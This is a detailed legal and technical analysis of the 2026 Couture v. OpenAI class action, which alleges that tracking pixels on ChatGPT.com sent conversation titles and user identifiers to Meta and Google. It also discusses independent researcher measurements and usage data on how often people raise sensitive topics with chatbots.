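# How private are chatbot conversations? The sensitivity argument in the 2026 ChatGPT data-sharing lawsuit

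## What is the lawsuit, and which laws does it rest on?

*Couture v. OpenAI Global, LLC* is a privacy lawsuit over ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Amargo Couture, a ChatGPT user who lives in San Diego, filed it on 13 May 2026 in the federal district court for the Southern District of California (No. 3:26-cv-03000, Judge Marilyn Huff). Couture alleges that OpenAI built tracking code from Meta and Google into ChatGPT.com, and that the code sent both companies the topics of users' conversations along with identifiers showing whose conversations they were. She wants the case to proceed as a class action, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position. No reported ruling has tested her allegations.

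A tracking pixel is code on a web page that makes the visitor's browser report the visit to another company. The Meta Pixel, which Couture's lawyers call by its older name, the Facebook Pixel, lets website owners measure and target advertising. Google Analytics measures what visitors do on a site, and site owners can link it to Google's advertising products. Both tools are ordinary, but Couture objects to OpenAI's alleged use of them on ChatGPT's website. In the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that opened the case, her lawyers at Bursor & Fisher stress that people ask ChatGPT about their health, money and legal troubles, and argue that they expect privacy when they do.

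How much the sensitivity argument matters depends on the law a judge applies it to. The complaint contains four legal claims, or counts. Sensitivity matters a great deal to one of them and has some bearing on two more. The fourth could succeed even if none of the conversations were sensitive.

### The parties and the course of the case

The only defendant is OpenAI Global, LLC, a Delaware company based in San Francisco. Meta and Google allegedly received the data, but Couture has not sued them, as PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026) points out. A similar March 2026 complaint against Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, also named Meta and Google as defendants. Their conduct still matters in Couture's case, because on one of the counts OpenAI would be liable only for helping them do something unlawful.

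The complaint gives little detail about Couture herself and quotes none of her queries. She alleges that throughout 2025 and 2026 she entered ChatGPT queries about her health, her finances and other private matters. She had Facebook and Google accounts and used them in the same browser as ChatGPT. A browser logged in to those accounts can identify its user to Meta and Google.

The proposed class includes everyone whose personal information and ChatGPT communications reached third parties through the website. A California subclass covers California residents who used the site while in the state. Bursor & Fisher estimate that the class has millions of members and give no dates for the period it covers. Membership depends on whether a user's data was disclosed, which is itself in dispute, and a user whose browser blocked the tracking code may have had nothing disclosed. A judge would have to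 approve the class before Couture could represent anyone but herself.

Couture's lawsuit was the second attempt. On 5 May 2026 another Californian, Saje Lim, sued OpenAI in the Northern District of California over the same two tracking tools. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) described it as one of the first federal cases about information people submit to AI chatbots. According to Top Class Actions (2026), a news site that follows such suits, Lim had the same three lawyers as Couture, relied on the same statutes and proposed the same kind of nationwide class and California subclass. *ChatGPT, Adtech, and the Legal Meaning of a Private Query*, an essay that the p4sc4l newsletter credits to ChatGPT, reports that Lim withdrew her case on 13 May "without prejudice", meaning that she remained free to sue again. The essay lists several possible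 reasons but doesn't settle on one. Couture's complaint reached the court in San Diego, also on 13 May.

OpenAI responded in mid-July with a motion to dismiss, which asks a court to end a case early because the complaint, even if true, states no valid claim. It argued that Couture had consented to the disclosures by accepting its privacy policy, and it asked for a hearing on 5 October, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT users privacy suit* (2026). Before Huff ruled, Couture amended her complaint. The new version, dated 5 August, puts more emphasis on sensitivity, quoting OpenAI's own publications about how many people bring ChatGPT their health and money questions. OpenAI moved to dismiss that version too, on 19 August. It repeated the consent argument and accused Couture of recasting ubiquitous web analytics as eavesdropping tools, according to the summary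 in MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026). Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026) reported that Huff had tentatively set a hearing for 2 November. By early December 2026 there was no public report of that hearing or of a ruling.

The amended complaint is now the one before the judge, and press accounts of it mention no count that Couture added or dropped. MLex's *Amended US claims filed against OpenAI over alleged wiretapping* (2026) still describes a case about wiretap laws. The sentence MLex quotes from the amended complaint, which begins "Despite reasonable expectations of privacy", also appeared in the May complaint and in Lim's earlier one. The core of the theory seems unchanged across all three versions, and the May complaint remains the best guide to the counts.

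| Count | Law | On whose behalf | Money sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Federal Wiretap Act | The whole class | $10,000, or $100 a day, for each violation |
| II | California Invasion of Privacy Act, section 631 | The California subclass | $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual damages if that is more |
| III | California Invasion of Privacy Act, section 632 | The California subclass | The same as for section 631 |
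| IV | Invasion of privacy under California's constitution and common law | The whole class | No fixed sum |

### The federal Wiretap Act

The Federal Wiretap Act is the US law against intercepting communications. Couture's lawyers call it the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, or ECPA, after the statute that extended it to electronic messages. To win on this count, she has to show that OpenAI intentionally intercepted an electronic communication or got someone else to do so. Interception means acquiring the contents of the communication through a device. Bursor & Fisher define "device" broadly, to include the tracking code, users' browsers and phones, the companies' servers and "the plan" that OpenAI, Meta and Google allegedly carried out.

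The harder term to satisfy is "contents", which the statute defines as information concerning the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, as opposed to data about its sending. Much of the data that Couture says left ChatGPT does not count as contents on its own. A Facebook ID or a hashed email address identifies a person but does not reveal what they typed. Hashing turns an address into a fixed string of characters, which a company that already holds the address can still match. The count therefore relies on the conversation title, the short label ChatGPT generates for a chat, which also appears as the title of the browser tab. Couture alleges that Meta and Google received the title together with the identifiers.

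The definition applies whether or not the contents are private or embarrassing. A title about a football result conveys the meaning of a conversation as surely as one about a tumour, so sensitivity is irrelevant at this step.

Sensitivity comes in later, through an exception to an exception. Under the party exception, federal law lets anyone taking part in a communication intercept it or allow someone else to. Either speaker on a phone call, for example, may record it without telling the other. A ChatGPT user writes to OpenAI, so OpenAI is plainly a party, and on the face of the statute it could let Meta and Google intercept the messages. Couture's lawyers cite *In re Facebook, Inc. Internet Tracking Litigation*, a 2020 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, revived privacy claims over Facebook's tracking of people on other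 websites. The court refused to treat Facebook as a party merely because browsers had sent it duplicate requests. That ruling is of limited help to Couture because Facebook was an outsider to those communications, while ChatGPT users were writing to OpenAI itself.

She needs the crime-tort exception instead. The party exception does not apply if the party intercepted the communication to commit a crime or a civil wrong (a tort). Bursor & Fisher argue that the recipients committed the wrong after the interception, when they allegedly linked users' queries to advertising profiles they already held. The argument comes from *Brown v. Google*, a 2021 decision by a federal court in California, which treated this kind of matching as "a further use" of the data and held that it could satisfy the crime-tort exception.

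The word "further" matters because the exception would cancel the rule if an interception could count as its own wrongful purpose. Couture's lawyers name two kinds of wrong, a breach of California's wiretap law and invasion of privacy. OpenAI can reply that the first is just the same interception under a different statute. The second depends on how offensive the conduct was, so the subject of the conversation starts to matter. Hardly anybody would be outraged to learn that an advertising profile contained a question about an old Super Bowl, but a question about bankruptcy or an HIV test is more likely to cause outrage. That may be why two of the three decisions the complaint cites on this point, *R.C. v. Walgreen* and *Marden v. LMND Medical Group*, involved a pharmacy chain and a medical group.

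Even then, the exception would apply only if Couture persuaded the court that OpenAI acted in order to commit the wrong. A harmful result is not enough. A company that installs an advertising pixel will normally answer that its purpose was to measure its advertising.

### California's wiretap law

Couture's lawyers plead the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) as well as the federal law because CIPA is stricter about consent. It requires everyone in a communication to consent before an outsider may read or record it, so both OpenAI and its users must have agreed. The main dispute in both motions to dismiss is whether users agreed by accepting OpenAI's terms.

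California passed the act in 1967 to deal with telephone wiretaps (PPC Land, *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims*), and its text still refers to wires, lines and cables. Couture's lawyers rely on later decisions that apply the act to the internet. In *Matera v. Google* (2016), for example, a federal court in the Northern District of California held that the act covers new technologies and that judges should read it broadly.

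The second count rests on Section 631, which forbids tapping a line. It also forbids reading a message, or trying to learn its "contents or meaning", without the consent of all parties while the message is in transit or as someone sends or receives it in California, and it forbids using information obtained in that way. The section also applies to anyone who "aids, agrees with, employs, or conspires with" a person doing these things. According to PPC Land, Couture uses this aiding clause against OpenAI.

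On this count, Couture must therefore show that Meta and Google wilfully read users' messages, or tried to learn what they meant, while the messages were in transit, and that OpenAI helped them. Her lawyers keep repeating that the transmissions happened "in real time" because a company that handed over stored records a week later would not obviously fall under this part of the section. The complaint alleges both elements, and adds that OpenAI intended the two companies to learn "some meaning" of what users had asked. Proving what Meta and Google did with the data will be difficult because they hold the best evidence of it and neither is a defendant.

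Section 631 protects "any message, report, or communication" and does not mention sensitivity. It is a little odd that the lawyers introduce the case with health, money and legal trouble, because the Section 631 count fits the alleged facts most directly and does not require the information to be sensitive. If the titles count as contents and users did not consent, the complaint's own example, "Super Bowl 2005 Winner", would support the claim as well as a title about a diagnosis.

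The third count rests on section 632, which is narrower. It forbids using an electronic amplifying or recording device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. A communication is confidential if the circumstances reasonably suggest that a party wants it "to be confined to the parties thereto". Bursor & Fisher argue that ChatGPT conversations meet this test partly because people put personal, financial and medical information in them.

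Subject matter helps here, because someone describing a symptom or a debt usually wants fewer listeners than someone asking for a recipe. But the topic is only one of the circumstances that count under the statute. Others include whether other people were present and what the parties were told about who might see their words. A trivial exchange in a closed room could therefore qualify, and clear notice of an audience might disqualify an intimate one. OpenAI's published policies matter to this count both as evidence of consent and as part of the circumstances in which people typed.

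In this count, the lawyers accuse Meta and Google of eavesdropping and recording. The May complaint does not explain how OpenAI is liable for their conduct, and the wording it quotes from section 632 has no aiding clause like the one in section 631.

### Invasion of privacy

The fourth count combines the right to privacy in California's constitution with an older civil wrong, intrusion upon seclusion. This means intruding on a private matter in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The constitutional claim is similar, and requires a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious invasion of it. Couture's lawyers call the alleged disclosures an "egregious breach" of social norms. They say the law should protect people's interests in keeping sensitive information from spreading or being misused, and in going about personal activities, including visits to websites, without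 being watched.

Sensitivity matters most on this count, because a judge can hardly decide how offensive a disclosure was without asking what it disclosed. Plaintiffs can lose on this point. Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit* reports that a federal judge in California recently dismissed a proposed class action alleging that Meta's pixel had collected information from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Meta received anything personal or embarrassing.

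Couture's May complaint faces the same objection. It alleges that she asked about her health and finances, but it quotes no such question and no title that ChatGPT made from one. The only conversation it documents is about the Super Bowl. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss must take her factual allegations as true, which gives her some protection at this stage. But general statements that a person's queries were "sensitive" may still not be enough to show that a disclosure was highly offensive.

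The drafting of this count does not help, because it refers to "protected health information" and "patients' private communications", although ChatGPT's users are not OpenAI's patients. The section 632 count opens with a stray reference to California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, which appears nowhere else among the claims. Lim's complaint, by the same lawyers, had similar wording that came from lawsuits over healthcare tracking, according to the essay from p4sc4l, and Couture's wording probably has the same origin. This matters because plaintiffs suing over a hospital's website could start from a patient's relationship with the hospital, whereas Couture has to show from the nature of the conversations themselves that users of a general-purpose chatbot deserve comparable protection.

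### What Couture is asking for

Couture wants a jury trial, an order stopping the alleged disclosures, and money. The two California wiretap counts carry $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual damages if that is more, and a plaintiff can claim the $5,000 without a measurable loss. That amount is the same for every violation, so if Couture won under section 631, a user whose football question reached Meta would be entitled to the same $5,000 as one whose question concerned an abortion.

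If 100,000 Californians in a class action each proved one violation, OpenAI would owe $500 million at $5,000 per violation. If each proved ten, it would owe $5 billion. The 100,000 is hypothetical, and no court has approved a class in this case or decided whether a violation means a person, a conversation or each separate transmission to Meta or Google. The class-action statute Couture relies on to sue in federal court requires claims worth more than $5 million in total, which 1,001 Californians with one violation each would exceed.

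The federal count could add to this, and it covers the whole country. Couture asks for $10,000 or $100 a day for each violation, and the daily rate comes to more once a violation has lasted over a hundred days. The privacy count has no set amount, so a jury would have to put its own value on the intrusion. What people had told ChatGPT would then affect the amount as well as the verdict.

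## What information is said to have left ChatGPT, and how much does it reveal?

The most specific evidence in Couture's complaint is the title ChatGPT gave one conversation, "Super Bowl 2005 Winner". A browser allegedly sent it from ChatGPT.com to Meta and Google, along with cookies identifying the person who had asked the question. The example shows only the title being sent, although in places her lawyers write as if the tracking code copied users' queries outright. Two of the three academic teams that tested ChatGPT in spring 2026 also saw titles leave the site, though they disagree about which company received them.

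### From the question to the tracking code

ChatGPT uses a conversation's title as the title of the web page, and tracking code routinely reads page titles. According to Bursor & Fisher, after the browser requests a page from OpenAI's server, Meta's script on that page makes the browser send Meta details of the page and any identifying cookies. Google Analytics works in much the same way. The lawyers add that Meta's tools collect a page's address and metadata by default, so OpenAI could have sent titles to Meta without anyone at the company deciding to.

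Collecting page titles is fairly harmless on most websites. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop page titled "Men's Running Shoes", which shows that somebody may want to buy shoes. On a chatbot site, the page title is a summary of what the user asked. The four researchers, from Stony Brook University, used a modified browser to log what tracking scripts did on nine chatbot sites. Google Analytics read the title from a standard property of the page, and the Meta Pixel copied the text of the title element in the page's code. Both scripts would do the same on a shop's website.

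That finding helps both sides. If titles left ChatGPT by default, they probably left routinely, not just in the Super Bowl example. But Couture's wiretap counts require intent, and OpenAI could answer that it installed ordinary analytics and never meant to share conversations. However, at least one competitor seems to have anticipated the problem. According to LeakyLM, a site where researchers at the IMDEA Networks institute in Madrid published tests of four chatbots, Anthropic had configured the connection between its chatbot Claude and Meta to block conversation titles.

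Bursor & Fisher allege that the transmission to Meta was "simultaneous" with the query. This may oversimplify the timing, because the title doesn't exist until ChatGPT has processed the question. On some of the nine sites that Bekos and colleagues examined, the tracking code reported the page view too early to include the title. The code sent the title only when the user later opened an existing conversation, which it treats as a new page. All nine sites leaked titles at that point. ChatGPT was not among the nine because it no longer had the trackers when this test was run, so the timing of its transmissions remains unclear.

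The timing could matter under section 631 of California's wiretap law, which covers messages in transit. If Meta received a title only when a user reopened an old chat, OpenAI could argue that the message had already arrived. Couture could reply that OpenAI was sending the title to the user again at that moment, and that this was also a communication.

### The Super Bowl capture

The complaint's example starts with the question "Who won the Superbowl in 2005?" According to PPC Land (2026), which described the accompanying images, the browser sent data to Meta at 18:18:03 Eastern time on 28 April 2026. The request included "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" in a field named "pmd[title]", along with two Facebook cookies.

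In the evidence about Google, the title appears in a field named "dt", which Google Analytics uses for page titles. The cookie with the user's Google profile ID appears in a call to Google's advertising service at 18:17:19. Bursor & Fisher present the cookie and the title in separate paragraphs, so it is less clear than with Meta that both were sent in one request. Google could probably connect them anyway, if both came from the same browser.

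The complaint mentions five identifiers in all.

| Identifier | Alleged recipient | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| c_user cookie | Meta | The unencrypted Facebook ID of the account logged in on that browser |
| fr cookie | Meta | An encrypted Facebook ID and a browser identifier, which the browser may send even after the user has logged out |
| _fbp cookie | Meta | An identifier for the browser, which works even if the visitor has no Facebook account |
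| Secure-3PSID cookie | Google | The user's Google profile ID |
| Hashed email, in a field named "em" | Google | A string computed from the address the user gave ChatGPT |

Anyone who has a user's Facebook ID can look up that user's profile and name, according to Bursor & Fisher, so the c_user cookie in effect links the title to a name. That name belongs to the account's owner, who may not have been the person typing. The data sent can also depend on the browser. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) notes that Safari and Firefox have tracking protection that Chrome lacks. Couture does not name the browser she used.

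Google can identify a user even when the email address it receives is hashed. The same address always produces the same string, so Google can hash the addresses it already holds and look for a match. Bursor & Fisher are right that Google can identify the user, but wrong to write that it can "decrypt" the hash, because nobody can run a common hash function such as SHA-256 backwards to recover the address.

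Hashing offers some protection against an outsider who sees the string but has no addresses to compare it with, and almost none against a company with a huge list of them. Jazlan and colleagues add that a company receiving the same hash from several websites can link a person's activity across them. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has warned businesses about this for years. It states, in a passage quoted by Bursor & Fisher, that hashes "can still be used to identify users".

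### What a title leaves out

For the Super Bowl question, the title gives away nearly everything the user typed. Most sensitive questions are longer. Suppose a user wrote the following, which is invented:

"I found a lump in my left breast last week. My mother died of breast cancer at 41. I lost my insurance when I was laid off in March. Where can I get a scan without my husband finding out?"

ChatGPT might title this conversation "Breast Lump Scan Options". If that title reached Meta with a Facebook ID, Meta could infer that a particular person was worried about breast cancer. It would not learn about her mother, job, insurance or husband, or see ChatGPT's reply. It also could not tell whether she was asking for herself, for a friend or for a character in a novel. If the title were "Low-Cost Scan Options", Meta would learn very little and might not guess that the subject was medical.

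A chat title shared outside ChatGPT could also contain an inference the user never typed. For example, someone might describe bleeding and cramps without naming a cause, and a model could title the chat "Possible Miscarriage Symptoms".

Bekos and colleagues note that long-lived cookies let a tracking company join successive conversations into one profile. If the same invented user later had chats titled "Health Insurance After Layoff" and "Filing for Divorce in California", the company would learn from the three titles together much of what the first had left out.

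All of this assumes that ChatGPT's titles describe sensitive subjects plainly, and they may not. According to PPC Land, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, a managing director at the privacy professionals' association IAPP, raised this point on LinkedIn the day after Couture sued. He wrote that an ordinary web page has a fixed title, whereas a model writes ChatGPT's titles during the conversation, probably based mainly on the user's first message. He didn't know whether OpenAI instructs that model to keep health information or personal details out of the titles. If he is right about the first message, a chat that starts with a recipe and later turns to a sensitive subject may keep its harmless title.

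When Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 other chatbots, Kimi, Claude, Manus, Gemini and Genspark put the question or a keyword from it, such as "pregnancy", into the page title. So filtering titles is not standard across the industry, though OpenAI may still do it. Typing a handful of sensitive questions into ChatGPT would give a fair idea of what its titles look like today, but would not establish how it titled Couture's chats in 2025.

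Trackers on some chatbots have collected far more than titles. In tests by Jazlan and colleagues, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent the user's question and parts of the reply, in readable text, to Microsoft Clarity. Clarity is a "session replay" tool, which records what appears on a visitor's screen so a site's owner can watch how people use the site. Bekos and colleagues found that nine of the 42 chatbots they studied, not including ChatGPT, sent users' exact words to tracking companies.

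### What the complaint does not show

Bursor & Fisher have no capture of a full prompt or a reply being sent to Meta or Google. They also give no sensitive example, which is strange in a lawsuit about sensitive subjects. It would have taken them a minute to type in a question about an illness and record what the browser sent. Perhaps they preferred an example that wouldn't embarrass anyone, or the sensitive titles they saw were too bland to help.

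The lawyers present the football question as something "a user" might ask and do not say whose browser produced the capture. They give no title from Couture's own chats, so they connect her to the alleged disclosures by inferring that what happened in that browser must have happened in hers. That inference is reasonable if the code treated every user alike.

Couture's allegations cover 2025 and 2026, but the captures come from a single day in April 2026, so they also cannot show when OpenAI installed the code or whether it worked the same way a year earlier. OpenAI's records should show both.

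The complaint also contains little evidence of what happened to the data afterwards. Bursor & Fisher allege that Meta and Google immediately viewed each title and added it to their advertising datasets. They base this on the companies' general descriptions of their products, and have no example of an advertisement or advertising category that came from a ChatGPT title. The IMDEA researchers also had no evidence that trackers were reading conversations, only that the trackers received data about them.

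The amended complaint may not have closed these gaps, since the account of it by Shopifreaks mentions no new captures.

### Independent measurements

The three academic teams worked separately from Couture's lawyers, and their results only partly agree with the complaint or with each other.

Jazlan and colleagues, at the University of California, Davis, started a new account on each of 20 chatbot sites, asked one question in Chrome and recorded the traffic until the reply was complete. Seventeen of the sites shared something with at least one outside company. A third party received an identifier for the chat from ChatGPT, but no words from the question. However, the test was poorly suited to catching chat titles. Bekos and colleagues argue that recordings of a single question miss titles that are sent only when a user moves between chats.

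The IMDEA researchers saw ChatGPT send the title and web address of the conversation to Google Analytics. This happened only to logged-in users of the free version, whether or not they had accepted cookies. ChatGPT's security settings also permitted connections to Facebook, TikTok and other advertising companies, but the researchers did not observe any. They called their findings preliminary in IMDEA Networks' press release *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (6 May 2026).

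A ChatGPT conversation's address reveals less than the page addresses in lawsuits over hospital websites, which could name a disease. It contains an identifier, and only the user can open the page unless they have chosen to share it. Google could use the address to recognise that two events belonged to the same chat, but not to read the chat. By contrast, the IMDEA researchers found that anyone with the link could open many Grok conversations by default.

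Bekos and colleagues ran the most thorough test, between 6 and 20 May 2026. They asked each of 25 general-purpose chatbots about the weather in a city, opened a new chat to ask for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood, and then switched between the two chats. Thirteen of the chatbots sent conversation titles to tracking companies. ChatGPT sent titles to Meta and the user's email address to Google.

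| Source | Date | What reached Meta | What reached Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursor & Fisher | Captured 28 April 2026 | Title and Facebook ID | Title, Google profile ID and hashed email |
| Jazlan and colleagues | Published April 2026 | No words from the question | No words from the question |
| LeakyLM | Published May 2026 | Nothing observed | Title and conversation address |
| Bekos and colleagues | Measured 6–20 May 2026 | Title | Email address, plain or hashed |

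Bekos and colleagues did not count ChatGPT among the chatbots where one company could tie a conversation to a user's email address, because the title and the email went to different companies. That understates the risk for someone like Couture, because the researchers began each session in a clean browser with no cookies, so Meta had no Facebook login to recognise. If a user were logged in to Facebook in the same browser, Meta would not need the email address, since the c_user cookie already identifies the account.

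The teams may have got different results because OpenAI was not running the same code for everyone. The IMDEA researchers suggest that a tracker's activity could depend on the type of account, the user's location or a trial that OpenAI was running on some users. Bekos and colleagues saw ChatGPT leak at least 12 times as much to trackers when they registered with a Gmail address as when they used a non-Gmail address. They ran only one session of each kind, so the difference could be due to chance.

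Together, the measurements make it likely that ChatGPT was sending titles to both companies in spring 2026, but they don't show that it did so for every user. If disclosure varied with account type or location, that would complicate a class action, because OpenAI could argue that the court would have to examine users one by one to decide who belongs to the class.

### Whether the code is still there

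OpenAI seems to have removed the trackers. Before submitting their paper, Bekos and colleagues found that the trackers collecting conversation titles were gone from both ChatGPT and Grok. They give no exact date, but they say that they took all their measurements between 6 and 20 May and that the trackers had disappeared before they ran their script-logging test. If both statements are accurate, OpenAI acted within about two weeks of Lim's lawsuit and a week of Couture's. Perplexity had likewise dropped the Meta Pixel by 3 April, three days after a user sued it.

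OpenAI does not appear to have announced or explained the change. Press reports of its motions to dismiss do not mention OpenAI denying that titles left the site, but it did not need to deny that at this stage.

The removal may also be incomplete. *ChatGPT Cookies*, a guide from the privacy-compliance vendor Captain Compliance, reports that Meta and Google were still in OpenAI's cookie inventory as of September. The inventory seems to cover OpenAI's websites generally, so the entries may not relate to ChatGPT conversations. Browser tests leave a bigger uncertainty because they cannot detect data that a company forwards from its own servers. The IMDEA researchers found signs of such forwarding at Claude and Grok, but not at ChatGPT.

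Removing the code would not affect Couture's claims for money over past disclosures, but it would weaken her case for a court order to stop further ones. With the code gone, nobody can fill the gaps in her complaint by repeating the experiment on the live site. The best remaining evidence is in the records of OpenAI, Meta and Google, which her lawyers could demand if the case survives the motion to dismiss. Some of this evidence may already be public, since Bekos and colleagues have published the traffic logs from all 42 chatbots they tested. Those logs should show the title ChatGPT gave the chat about the dentist.

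## Why does the suit call ChatGPT conversations sensitive, and does the evidence on use support it?

Couture's lawyers argue that people bring ChatGPT their most personal problems, and so reasonably expect the conversations to stay private. In May they offered almost no evidence that people do this. OpenAI had already published better evidence. By its own count, one user in four asks about healthcare in any given week. But most messages to ChatGPT are about something else, and no published figure shows how many conversations are truly private.

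### The argument in the May complaint

In one paragraph near the start of the complaint, Bursor & Fisher write that ChatGPT answers almost any question, including those on sensitive topics "like the user's finances, health, and legal issues", and that people increasingly rely on it for advice about their most personal problems. Couture does not say that any of her own queries concerned a legal problem.

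The later counts build on that paragraph. The lawyers claim that users had an "objectively reasonable expectation of privacy" in what they typed and expected it to stay with OpenAI partly because of the information's "protected nature". The lawyers don't explain what protects it, unless the stray reference to California's medical confidentiality law is meant as the explanation.

The only figure the lawyers offer comes from Cyberhaven, a company that sells software for preventing data leaks. In February 2023, Cyberhaven estimated that the average company "leaks confidential material to ChatGPT hundreds of times per week". The estimate was three years old when Couture sued, and it covers employees pasting in company data, so it doesn't show how often people discuss their illnesses or debts. The lawyers add that "the same is true of individuals" but cite no source.

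Other wording besides the reference to "patients" also seems to come from lawsuits over medical websites. One passage describes advertisers targeting people according to "the conditions about which users took actions" on the site, which would make sense for a hospital's website but makes very little sense for ChatGPT's. Two footnotes give 26 December 2023 as the date the lawyers last visited Meta's help pages, a year before the earliest of Couture's alleged chats. The lawyers also write that users did not expect OpenAI to "sell their data to dozens of parties", although they allege no sale and name only two recipients.

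Because the May complaint reuses text, it gives a judge little information about why ChatGPT users in particular expect privacy. Lawyers often reuse text, and doing so does not make the allegations false.

### What the August amendment took from OpenAI

According to Shopifreaks, Couture's amended complaint cites a January report that calls ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" consulted by 40 million people a day, and a June report that 200 million people a month ask it about money. She also alleges that OpenAI is pushing users to tell the chatbot things they would otherwise tell only a doctor or a close friend.

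This is a better argument than the one in May. If OpenAI invited people to confide in ChatGPT, it can less easily argue that they should have expected others to see their conversations. OpenAI replies that its policies let it share prompts with vendors whatever the subject, including health and budgeting.

In the January report, *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), OpenAI writes that more than 40 million people "turn to ChatGPT every day with healthcare questions." It adds that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users sends a prompt about healthcare each week, and that over 5% of all messages are about healthcare. OpenAI calls ChatGPT an "ally" of patients and healthcare providers in the United States.

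Those three figures are worldwide, but Couture is suing on behalf of US residents. They also appear to cover all ChatGPT users, including those on its phone apps, while the tracking code she complains about was on the website. So the 40 million includes many people who could not join her class. The report's US figures are much smaller and narrower. For example, OpenAI counted nearly 2 million messages a week about health insurance, and an average of more than 580,000 health messages a week from places over 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital.

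OpenAI took the usage figures from what it calls "anonymized ChatGPT message data", but does not explain how it decided which messages were about healthcare. The category includes comparing insurance plans and disputing bills, and may include questions that nurses and medical students ask for work. Many of those messages would reveal nothing about the user's own health.

The report also draws on a survey, but descriptions of it differ. OpenAI writes that three in five US adults had used AI tools for their health in the previous three months. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) describes a survey of ChatGPT users, conducted by an AI-powered tool called Knit. If both refer to the same survey, the three-in-five figure would overstate how common this use is among Americans.

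The individual stories in the report may help Couture more than the totals. Rich Kaplan, who lives in Seattle and has a rare clotting disease, used ChatGPT to appeal an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment, and then to review his list of medicines. Ayrin Santoso, in San Francisco, typed in her mother's symptoms after her mother suddenly lost her vision in Indonesia. OpenAI presents both as examples of good use. People would ordinarily have these conversations with a doctor, and Santoso's was about her mother's health, not her own.

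OpenAI also found that seven in ten health conversations in the US take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. This fits the claim that people use the chatbot when they can't reach a doctor. But 15 of every 24 hours fall outside clinic hours, so a large majority of conversations about almost anything might too.

The finance report is harder to identify. The 200 million figure appears in OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), a product announcement dated 15 May, two days after Couture first sued. OpenAI updated the announcement on 25 June, so it may be the "June report" in the amended complaint. OpenAI writes that "more than 200 million people come to ChatGPT every month for budgeting", questions about investments, "comparing different paths" and planning for future goals, among other things.

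The announcement doesn't include the method behind the figure, and a list that ends in "and more" could cover a great deal. Asking whether to declare bankruptcy reveals far more about a person than asking what an index fund is. Will Robinson, chief technology officer of Plaid, repeats the figure in Plaid's announcement, but Plaid supplies the connection between ChatGPT and users' bank accounts, so it is hardly an independent source.

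OpenAI's products give some support to the allegation that it is pushing users to disclose more. The May announcement introduced a feature for linking bank accounts to ChatGPT. In July, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI let adult users link Apple Health data and records from some US hospitals, even on the free plan. It promised not to use the connected health data to target advertisements or train its foundation models. Couture's case is about what people type, and Couture does not allege that any linked record reached Meta or Google. OpenAI also seems to have removed the trackers before July. But the promise shows that OpenAI treats health information as needing extra care when it arrives as a medical record.

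### Most messages are about something else

The largest study of ChatGPT use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by Aaron Chatterji, Thomas Cunningham and colleagues. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, and one member, David Deming, is an economist at Harvard. In its summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI says the study covered 1.5 million conversations. The main sample was smaller, with about 1 million messages chosen at random from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Sherwood News' *Here's how people are actually using ChatGPT*. Software, rather than human readers, sorted the messages by topic.

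*What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the three biggest topics were practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%). In the working paper's more detailed categories, health, fitness, beauty and self-care accounted for 5.7% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. Together they made up 7.6%, or about one message in 13.

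That figure is only a rough guide to how much is sensitive. It includes requests that aren't sensitive, such as those for workout plans, which count as health and fitness. It also misses some sensitive requests about law and personal finance, because the researchers had no separate category for either. A question about an eviction could fall under practical guidance or information, and a letter asking a landlord for more time would probably count as writing.

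The sample also covers only logged-in adults who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train its models on their messages. People who discuss sensitive matters are probably more likely to opt out or to use ChatGPT without an account. If so, the true share of sensitive messages is higher than the study suggests, though nobody knows by how much.

OpenAI has released newer figures in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* and *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. Both are part of OpenAI Signals, a programme that publishes data for researchers studying AI's effect on the economy. The data breaks usage down by categories such as age, language and country, which is of limited use for estimating how many conversations contain sensitive information.

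Surveys by other organisations suggest that personal questions are common, but they measure different things. The market research company EMARKETER found in May that health and wellness was the most common subject among consumers who use AI for personal guidance, according to its article *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. In a Harris Poll survey for NerdWallet's *Using AI for personal finances*, 29% of Americans who had acted on a chatbot's financial advice said it had hurt their finances, and 39% said it had helped. Both groups were asking about their own money. Neither survey shows how many ChatGPT conversations involve personal questions.

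### A small share of messages can mean a lot of people

OpenAI was processing 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*. At that volume, even 7.6% would be about 190 million messages a day.

The number of people matters more than the number of messages because a class action's members are people. According to OpenAI's figures, just over 5% of messages concern healthcare, but 25% of users, or about 200 million people, send at least one such message in a week. The share of users is higher because someone who asks one question about a rash counts, even if the rest of their messages that week are about recipes and spreadsheets.

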